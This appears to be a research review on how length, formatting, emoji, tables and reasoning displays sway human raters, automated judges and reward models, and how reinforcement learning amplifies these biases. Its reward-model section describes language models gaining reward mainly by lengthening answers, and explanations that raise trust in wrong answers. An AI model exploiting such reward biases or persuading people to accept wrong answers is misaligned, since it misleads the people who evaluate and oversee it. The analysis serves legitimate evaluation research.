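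The 57% figure depends on how well GLM 5.2 recognizes accurate answers. To check this, Fradkin and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the answers without seeing GLM's scores. When they grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of answers. But Opus put only 46% of the answers GLM scored as middle in the same group, and a score of 7 is at the border between middle and high. If GLM's distinction between a 7 and a 10 is often wrong, people's preference for the better answer is probably stronger than the 57% figure suggests.

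Errors in the scores could also exaggerate the effect of length. If longer answers are more accurate in ways that GLM missed, the regression will attribute the effect of that accuracy to length. Disagreement between the two models was not clearly related to length, tables or emoji, which is reassuring, but presentation could sway both in the same direction. An accuracy score also doesn't separately measure whether the steps of an argument support its conclusion. Only about 7% of the prompts were mathematical.

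Tables had a small effect on average, but users varied widely in how much they liked them. For the average user, an answer with a table would beat an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. The weight on tables averages 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.78 between users. The answer with the table would win about 72% of the time for a user one standard deviation above the average, and about 35% of the time for a user one standard deviation below. By these estimates, 42% of users prefer the answer without the table.

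People disagreed even more about emoji, which 46% disliked. They disagreed less about length, since only 9% preferred shorter answers. Style control with a single weight for each feature doesn't capture these differences between people. If Arena's users changed, a model that uses many tables could gain or lose votes even if its answers stayed the same.

Users also seemed to differ in how much they cared about accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% gave it no weight, but that figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. A version without the assumption fits the votes equally well, and in it 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers. Neither version follows the same person over time, so some of the apparent differences between users may come from individuals' preferences changing from day to day.

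Fradkin and colleagues also tested how much presentation alone could improve a model's win rate. They simulated 100 users with preferences drawn from their estimates and turned each user's strongest preferences into an instruction, such as a request for tables or concise answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without these instructions. Based on the estimated preferences, users would prefer the answers tailored to them over the untailored ones 68% of the time.

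Links, emoji, tables and length produced nearly all of this gain, and changes in accuracy contributed little. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the formula scores working and broken links the same. No people voted on the new answers, so the 68% is a prediction.

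## Telling a confound from a real sign of quality

Style control lowers a model's score when its wins go along with extra length or markdown. That is a correction if voters were swayed by appearance and a mistake if they were responding to better answers. The case for correcting ratings usually runs like this:

1. Presentation moves ratings.
2. It does so apart from substance.
3. Raters would not endorse this on reflection.
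4. Developers should therefore remove the effect.

Arena votes alone don't establish even the opening claim, because long answers can win more often when no voter cares about length.

### A length effect without a preference for length

Suppose long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 60%, independently of each other. Voters who care only about correctness choose the right answer if just one is right, and otherwise flip a coin.

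| Contest | Share of contests | Won by the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the long answer is correct | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | 32% |
| Only the short answer is correct | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 0% |
| Both are correct | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | 24% |
| Both are wrong | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 60% |

Long answers win 60% of contests. A regression that includes length but not correctness gives length a weight of 0.41, the same weight it would give if voters liked long answers for their own sake.

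Now suppose model A writes long answers three-quarters of the time and model B writes them a quarter of the time. A is right 75% of the time and B 65%, so A wins 55% of their comparisons. But when both answers are long, or both are short, each model wins half. Style control therefore gives them equal scores and erases a real ten-point difference in accuracy.

Adding correctness to the regression solves the problem only if the measure of correctness is accurate. With a perfect answer key, the weight on length drops to zero, but if the grader mislabels one answer in ten, the long answer still wins about 53% of the pairs in which both answers got the same mark, because some of those pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. Errors in the automated accuracy scores that Fradkin and colleagues used could have the same effect.

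How closely length tracks correctness varies between collections of answers. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for automated judges, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. Correctness would not explain a strong preference for longer answers in a collection like that.

### Three causal roles

In the 80/60 example, length and correctness could share a cause, because a careful model writes out more steps and is also right more often. Padding one of its answers would not make it more correct, and these voters would not reward the padding.

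Presentation can also help readers see the quality of the reasoning. In the car problem, a table with a column of travel times lets a reader check the average speed. But presentation can also affect ratings when it has no link to quality, as invented words like "bensatonicity" did in the jargon experiments.

| Role of presentation | Effect of changing only the presentation | Effect of style control |
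|---|---|---|
| Shares a cause with correctness | Votes stay the same | Takes credit from the more careful model |
| Carries quality to the reader | Votes change and readers judge better | Removes a real benefit, or fails to detect it |
| Has no link to quality | Votes change and readers judge no better | Removes a bias |

Even if style control counted tables, it could miss a useful one, because it measures only whether tables win extra votes. Suppose a table raises a right answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, by making it easy to verify, and lowers a wrong answer's chance from 50% to 40%, by exposing the mistake. If half of all tables appear in wrong answers, answers with tables win 50% of the time overall, so the regression gives tables a weight of about zero, although voters are relying on them. If most tables appear in right answers, the weight is positive, and the adjustment subtracts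 some of the benefit that right answers get from their tables.

Evidence suggests that layout can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average. But those participants were learning from teaching materials, not looking for errors in competing answers.

Adjusting for a variable can also hide part of a real effect if the cause works partly through that variable. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed a direction linked to empathy from the internal activity of Gemma, a Google language model. Answers averaged 66 words, compared with 100 when it removed random directions, and an automated judge gave them lower scores for one kind of empathy. Most of that drop disappeared when the researchers controlled for length and prompt. But removing the empathy direction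 had itself shortened the answers, and saying less may be part of how a reply becomes less empathetic. The researchers relied instead on a separate classifier that did not reward length, which still showed a drop.

Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence of which role formatting plays in the French votes. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher raw ratings (r = 0.60), but this correlation fits all three roles because the ratings come from the same votes that formatting may have swayed. Their comparison with outside benchmarks didn't show which role formatting plays either. One feature can also play several roles at once, and a regression weight combines their effects.

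### Lengthening the weaker answer

An experiment that changes the presentation gives better evidence than a regression. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers then had the model produce new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the better ones by about as much as the originals had been shorter. Twelve practicing lawyers who had already judged the original versions judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the better answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original versions.

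To estimate how much of the original preference came with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that reversing the lengths reversed only the contribution of length, L, and left the contribution of everything else, Q, unchanged:

before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L

after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the better answer's original advantage came with its length. The remaining share, about a third, has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 6% to 57%.

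Lengthening an answer clearly changed the lawyers' votes, but it is less clear whether length had an effect apart from substance. Yang and colleagues note that a longer legal analysis may contain more useful points, and L would include the value of those points. The original votes also provide no evidence that each extra word helped. The lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length, and 66% in the quarter with the largest.

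*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations. 179 people estimated the chance that an AI's answer was right. Some explanations were short and others were long, with medians for the long ones of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Some replies gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers.

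Long explanations did not make people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person gives a random correct answer a higher estimate than a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50. The score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a clear difference. This is good evidence that length can raise trust without helping people judge, at least among laypeople facing hard questions. Experts might have made better use of the extra text. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also old.

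Preference can even be negatively correlated with quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, but stronger preference was correlated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria. These correlations don't show that raters preferred the answers because they were longer.

### Length as information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that length matters mostly because longer answers contain more information. The paper splits the quality a judge perceives into two parts. "Desirability" covers things like correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy.

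Their judge, a GPT-4 model from November 2023, did not reward length by itself. An answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, because repetition adds no information and makes the answer less coherent. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked for more or less detail, detailed answers beat the originals and concise ones lost to them. The win rate against the standard answers fell from 71% for answers of 600 to 800 words to 67% for those of 800 to 1,000 words.

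Hu and colleagues then had 25 people with expertise in language models compare answers. Against the standard reference answers, concise answers won 11% of the time and detailed ones 62%. Against references of similar length to the answer being tested, concise answers won 30% of the time and detailed ones 56%. Matching lengths cut the gap between detailed and concise answers roughly in half.

That doesn't mean half of the gap was bias. Hu and colleagues say themselves that longer answers carry more information, so matching length also removes much of the difference in information. The original comparison was fairer for a user who wanted that information. Their split also defines correctness as independent of length, which doesn't hold in the 80/60 example. This leaves it unclear how to classify a model that gets more answers right by working through more steps.

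### Randomizing the format

The effect of markdown is easy to test with an experiment. Software can remove bold and header formatting from an answer without changing a word, so an arena could randomly choose which of two answers keeps its markdown. That choice would be unrelated to which model was more careful, so if the formatted answer won more than half the time, by more than chance would explain, the formatting would be the cause. About 2,200 such votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53%.

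This would rule out a shared cause, but it wouldn't show whether formatting helps readers or merely attracts them. To test that, the researchers could use an answer key to select pairs in which only one answer is correct, then show some voters both answers with markdown and others both answers without it. If voters chose the correct answer more often with markdown, the markdown would be helping them judge.

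Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended such experiments in 2026.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Software can't easily change the length of an answer without changing anything else. Researchers can ask a language model to change only the length, but the model tends to make other edits too. If it also fixes typos, for example, comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of length with the effect of better spelling.

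Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They shorten a long answer, lengthen the result again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. If R is the score a reward model gives, the estimates are:

for a long answer: R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened)

for a short answer: R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened)

Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should have its cleaner spelling and habits of phrasing. Averaging over many answers gives the estimated effect of length.

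Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite" stars, and the reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored "It was great" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

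When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" people report in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They tested reward models, not people, so the result doesn't overturn the experiment with lawyers.

The proof that the method works rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature being tested. Typo correction probably meets the first assumption. Length is less likely to meet it, because a model has to invent content to lengthen an argument and choose what to drop to shorten it. The estimate then includes the effect of those additions or omissions.

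A model that reformats a wrong solution may also correct it, so someone has to check that every rewrite keeps the original error. Suppose a researcher asks a model to put the wrong solution to the car problem into a table, and the model changes 45 km/h to 40 without noting the change. If the researcher then compared the table with the original, they would credit the table with the improvement. Comparing the table with a version rewritten back into prose would avoid that, since both would give 40, but the experiment could no longer show whether a table makes people accept wrong answers.

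### What raters would endorse

Many raters give detail or brevity as a reason for their choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a collection of human preference data with written justifications. About 49% of the justifications contain words associated with correctness, and 31% contain words about length or detail, such as "thorough" or "concise". A rater who writes that they preferred an answer because it was more thorough would presumably stand by that reason on reflection.

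*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers, and finds that length had the strongest association with ratings. The survey had not asked about length, so this isn't evidence that people would reject the preference, which they may never have considered.

Some raters may have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct a preference on the spot from the cues in front of them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm may be less stable than judgments of a calculation, but raters may also have no settled view about tables that more thought would reveal.

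Raters' endorsement of a feature is also a poor test of whether it belongs in a rating of reasoning. Two-thirds of the participants in Leong and McKenzie's experiment thought that one should use neuroscience when judging an explanation, even though the neuroscience was irrelevant. The stronger argument for removing a feature's effect is that the feature doesn't help identify good reasoning. That argument holds whatever raters would endorse, but it applies only to ratings meant to measure reasoning. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, leaves open whether human preferences should be entirely independent of length, since users sometimes ask for more detail.

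### Three hard cases

A table that repeats the text adds no claims, but it may still help a reader notice a mistake. Charts that repeat figures from the text may inform readers slightly without persuading them, and a table could do the same. A version of style control that counted tables would treat a table that exposes an error the same as one that distracts from it. Telling the two apart requires readers' verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers.

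An equation can be a step in the argument. For example, a proof might rely on the claim that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which the equation (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1 proves. An answer that leaves out this step only asserts the claim, so a method that controls for the number of equations may penalize the only complete proof. To isolate the effect of notation, a researcher would have to put the equation into words rather than delete it.

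A header might lead a hurried rater to assume that a result has been properly verified when it hasn't. For example, the wrong solution to the car problem could end with a section headed "Check", which says that 45 is reasonable because it lies between 30 and 60. Every speed between 30 and 60 would pass that check, including the right one. Another solution might use the same header for a real check that divides the total distance by the total time. Style control would deduct the same amount for both headers. Deleting them would be fairer to the reader, but the rater would still have to read the text of each check.

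## How displayed reasoning changes people's trust in a model's answers

Many people who ask a language model for help with mathematics or science can't solve the problem themselves, so they judge the answer partly by the reasoning displayed with it. This is often a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text a model produces before or along with its answer. It may also be a summary of the trace, or an explanation the model writes afterwards to justify the answer. Any of these could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or could just make them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

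### Answers that readers can't check

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow a solution but not verify it, so they recruited high school graduates online. They gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

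Five groups of 25 people saw answers from DeepSeek R1 presented in different ways. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace in under 250 words, which is close to what commercial chatbots show. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation from a second model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and then reasons why it might be wrong.

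| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

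(The values of d′, the measure of discrimination, follow from the two acceptance rates.)

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more answers when shown traces (64.5%) or one-sided explanations (66%) than when shown the answer alone (57.3%). One-sided explanations raised acceptance by about 14 points for correct answers and 4 for wrong ones. Traces raised it only for correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%, and people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) was as high as with two-sided explanations. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

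They also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but the last column shows that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, probably because they had almost no information to judge it by.

The experiment is too small to rank the five conditions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 verdicts, so the margin of error on the difference between two values of d′ is about 0.5, which is more than any difference in the table. On average, the four kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 71% and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones (54% to 52%). That looks like a modest gain in discrimination, but it could be chance. More clearly, none of the explanations made people good at the task, since they accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in every condition.

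### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanation was the only one that both raised acceptance of correct answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones. In one published example, the AI correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer was that the solver might have misapplied a symmetry rule, and that the answer would have been π²/4 + 2 if one intermediate result had been −1 instead of 1.

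A solver could make those mistakes, but the text gives no reason to think that this one did. A reader who can't do the calculus might still notice how hypothetical the objections are. If objections to wrong answers usually identify real mistakes, readers could use the strength of the objections to judge whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues didn't test whether anyone read the explanations this way.

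A simpler possibility is that a list of possible errors makes people more cautious about all answers. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points compared with the one-sided explanation, but it also lowered acceptance of correct answers by 6 points. In signal detection terms, most of this change reflects a stricter criterion, and only a small part reflects better discrimination (0.54 compared with 0.44).

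### Helpfulness and familiarity

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the answering model produced the traces on the way to its answers and a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterward.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Their verdicts were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at catching errors. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had just accepted the answer. Most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, which suggests that people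 could sometimes sense a bad solution.

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they couldn't, verdicts were correct 47% of the time with the answer alone, 59% with a trace and 57% with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, verdicts were correct more often with the answer alone (80%) than with a trace (64%) or a two-sided explanation (62%). Explanations may distract people who already know what to look for. But few people claimed to know the answer to such hard problems, so the figures for this group could easily change in a larger study.

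### More confidence than accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues, who found that participants trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, also ran an experiment in which 122 people read explanations of the models' default length and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They scored about 0.59 on the same measure of discrimination as before, where guessing would score 0.50. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, which is no better than the results with explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

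The internal probabilities that the models assigned to each possible answer were much more informative, scoring 0.75 to 0.78. The models' calculations therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but the explanations mostly did not convey it.

Explanations can also make people surer of their predictions about a model without making the predictions much better. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to guess how GPT-4 would answer a slightly different question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly and the second whether *some* birds fly. People guessed once before and once after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

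When people saw the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy at predicting the model's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could be chance. Part of the rise in confidence may come from thinking about the same question a second time. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether people could tell when the model was wrong, since a person could predict all of its answers and believe every one.

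The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can mislead. People predicted the model's answer to the second question well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to that question. But some abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

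### Following predictions more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured how people used an AI's advice. The 320 participants read a short table of facts about a student or an adult, then decided whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Only some participants also read an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

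People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was less certain for persuasive explanations and not clear for extreme ones. None of the explanations clearly changed how often people made the right decision.

At first this seems odd, because following a source that is usually right should help. But the expected gain is small. If people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by only 2 points:

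0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2

An experiment of this size could easily miss that. Accuracy would improve unless people's reliance on wrong predictions grew more than twice as much as their reliance on right ones. In an analysis they had not planned, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. Both patterns fit a general increase in willingness to follow the AI, and neither suggests that the explanations helped people see when it was wrong.

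Unlike a calculation, these explanations had no chain of steps that a reader could check for errors, because they justified a forecast about a person. That difference might be why explanations seemed to help more in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has compared the two kinds of task directly.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Researchers can isolate tone more easily than most features of an explanation, because they can change a few words without changing the argument. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answers much more when the explanation sounded sure. This held for every model and both kinds of question.

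If the wording has no connection to the model's chance of being right, it only makes people more or less trusting. Steyvers and colleagues also analyzed only the judgments in which the phrase fit the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. In this subset, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people who had read the default explanations. However, these judgments were selected from existing data, and no participant saw a model that always matched its wording to its probability. Even in the selected data, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

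In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether tone affects people's ability to notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one scenario with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior in the scenario was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. In some cases, the researchers had deleted a key step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

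| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People overlooked most of the missing steps, even when there was no jargon to hide them, but they overlooked only about a third of the contradictions and invented details.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "it is evident" in another. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, which would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to 38%. People's trust in the model and agreement with its verdict didn't change, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

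The estimate combines flawed and unflawed reasoning, so it doesn't show whether confident wording makes errors harder to see or makes people less inclined to report any errors, including ones that aren't there. Moral questions, unlike mathematical ones, also have no agreed answer, and a person who shares the model's verdict may have little reason to examine the argument for it. People who agreed more with the verdict did report fewer errors (r = −0.29), but finding an error could equally have made them disagree.

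Marusich and colleagues tested explanations of similar length written in increasingly persuasive styles. People followed the model's predictions no more often with the extreme version than with the neutral one, and they took longer to decide. The extreme version's exaggerated and manipulative language may have made them wary.

### Layout and the search for errors

The layout of a model's reasoning is similar to the tables and headers that sway votes on chatbot answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a solution. They had GPT-5 answer questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in all six formats, and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. For one task, they then inserted a single error into some of the solutions. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in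 university classes, looked for errors, marked the important steps and chose a favorite format.

| Format | Chosen as favorite | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors located | Reported a shift in the reasoning | Agreement on the key step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 48% | 0.34 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 58% | 0.30 |
| Majority choice among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 45% | 0.37 |
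| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 60% | 0.26 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 56% | 0.19 |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 64% | 0.11 |

Agreement on the key step is how often participants agreed on which step led most directly to the answer. It is scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Lim and colleagues conclude that structure helps people notice where the reasoning changes direction but doesn't help them pick out the steps that matter. The second claim is better supported, since people agreed least on the key step with subproblems and templates. The advantage in noticing shifts is slight: 64% for templates against 58% for plain text, a difference of about three people. The study also counted a shift as noticed whenever someone chose a step instead of "none" or "not sure", whether or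 not the reasoning changed direction there.

Participants raised the fewest false alarms and located the most errors when solutions were written as plain step-by-step text. The false alarm rates are uncertain because each comes from fewer than 50 verdicts, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to a handful of people. The differences in locating errors are larger. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in plain text but only 57.1% in solutions that began with a plan, which was the most popular format.

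Structure in general doesn't seem to be the problem, though. People located 90.5% of the errors in solutions divided into subproblems, almost as many as in plain text. Afterwards, more people chose subproblems than any other format as the best for locating errors. Lim and colleagues treat that preference as a misjudgment because of the false alarms, but the format did work fairly well for locating real errors.

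The design also leaves other explanations open. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so a correct version could reveal the mistake in a flawed one. The order was random, which spreads this advantage across formats but doesn't remove it. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers inserted errors only into the subproblem and template formats, so the mix of questions with errors differed across formats. The formats also differed in length and wording because GPT-5 wrote each one from a different prompt.

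Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a more elaborate layout in an experiment with 80 people. They checked a model's solutions to four grade-school word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. About half the participants read ordinary step-by-step text. The others saw each step in its own block, with labels for its goal, premises and result, and could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on.

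People rated the labeled version more useful than ordinary text (5.83 vs. 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 vs. 5.69). But those who read it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and a small benefit from the labels is still possible.

Only 13 of the 37 people shown labeled steps recognized at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 shown ordinary text. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, the labels made people more likely to accept wrong solutions, though they were meant to make checking easier.

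Length, rather than layout, could be responsible. The labeled solutions were about three times as long, partly because of the markup and partly because each step repeated the information needed to check it. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have offset any benefit. A researcher could test the layout alone by giving both groups the longer text and showing the blocks, labels and links to only one.

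### The missing test of equations and tables

None of these experiments varies only the equations, tables or typeset mathematics in a model's reasoning, and none involves people grading a model's proof. The claim that these features lead people to accept bad reasoning from a model is therefore an inference from related evidence.

Formula typesetting happens to vary in Palod and colleagues' published example. The summary and the one-sided explanation have typeset formulas, while the trace and the two-sided explanation use plain text with expressions such as "x^2 cos x". Discrimination was slightly lower in the two groups with typeset formulas (0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.57 and 0.54). But the four texts also differ in length and argument, so these results provide almost no evidence about the effect of typesetting.

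The evidence for an effect comes mostly from other kinds of text, such as research abstracts with a meaningless equation and circular explanations with invented jargon. Some of this probably carries over to equations in a model's solution. But adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised readers' satisfaction more than their conviction, so equations may affect ratings much more than judgments of whether an answer is right.

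Extending the inference to proofs is even riskier. The people who grade proofs usually have mathematical training, and Eriksson's equation did not impress people with technical degrees. But a proof can fail because a step is missing, and Park and colleagues' participants noticed that kind of flaw least. Those participants were laypeople reading about moral questions, so mathematicians might do much better.

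Typesetting would be the easiest feature to test, because software can display the same formula as typeset mathematics or as a readable line of text without changing the argument. Researchers could show participants the one-sided explanations from Palod and colleagues' study, randomly assigning each person to one of the two displays.

Suppose typesetting made every answer look better by a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the average effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience. Acceptance of wrong answers would then rise from 58% to about 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a study would need around 600 verdicts on wrong answers for each display, roughly six times as many as Palod and colleagues had in each group. It would need about as many verdicts on correct answers to see whether acceptance of those rose too, and still more to detect a small change in how well people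 tell correct answers from wrong ones.

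## How reward models learn and amplify presentation preferences

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, usually by a modest margin. Reward models trained on those votes can have a much stronger bias toward such answers, and language models trained with the reward models' scores can have an even stronger one.

Researchers first saw this clearly with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three collections of preference pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one 55.7% to 63.1% of the time. Yet when they trained reward models on these collections and scored several answers to the same prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The preference for longer answers is slighter in a widely used collection from Anthropic, where Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen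 answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

The reward models had low confidence on most of the training pairs. When they were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, whether or not people had chosen it. A reward model can learn to favor the longer of two arguments even when it can't judge their quality.

Language models trained with reward models wrote longer answers. On one of three datasets, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length. On the other two, that share was 27% and 53%. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. Models trained with the formula beat the models they started from about as often as those trained with the real reward model did, 56% versus 58% of the time on the first dataset. Automated judges made these comparisons and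 may themselves have favored longer answers.

### Bold text, lists, links and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for similar preferences in formatting. They compared about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users with about 170,000 GPT-4 judgments from AlpacaEval, an automated test of chatbots. The table shows how many answers had each formatting feature.

| Feature | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
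|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has stronger formatting preferences than people. But people and GPT-4 judged different answers, and bold text may have been more common in the better models' answers in AlpacaEval.

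A clearer example of a preference for formatting comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, in which one prompt asks for the category of a news headline. Two models gave the same answer, "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold.

To test this systematically, the researchers took answers with a given feature, removed it, and asked GPT-4 and several reward models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time.

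| Judge or reward model | Bold text | Lists | Links | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |

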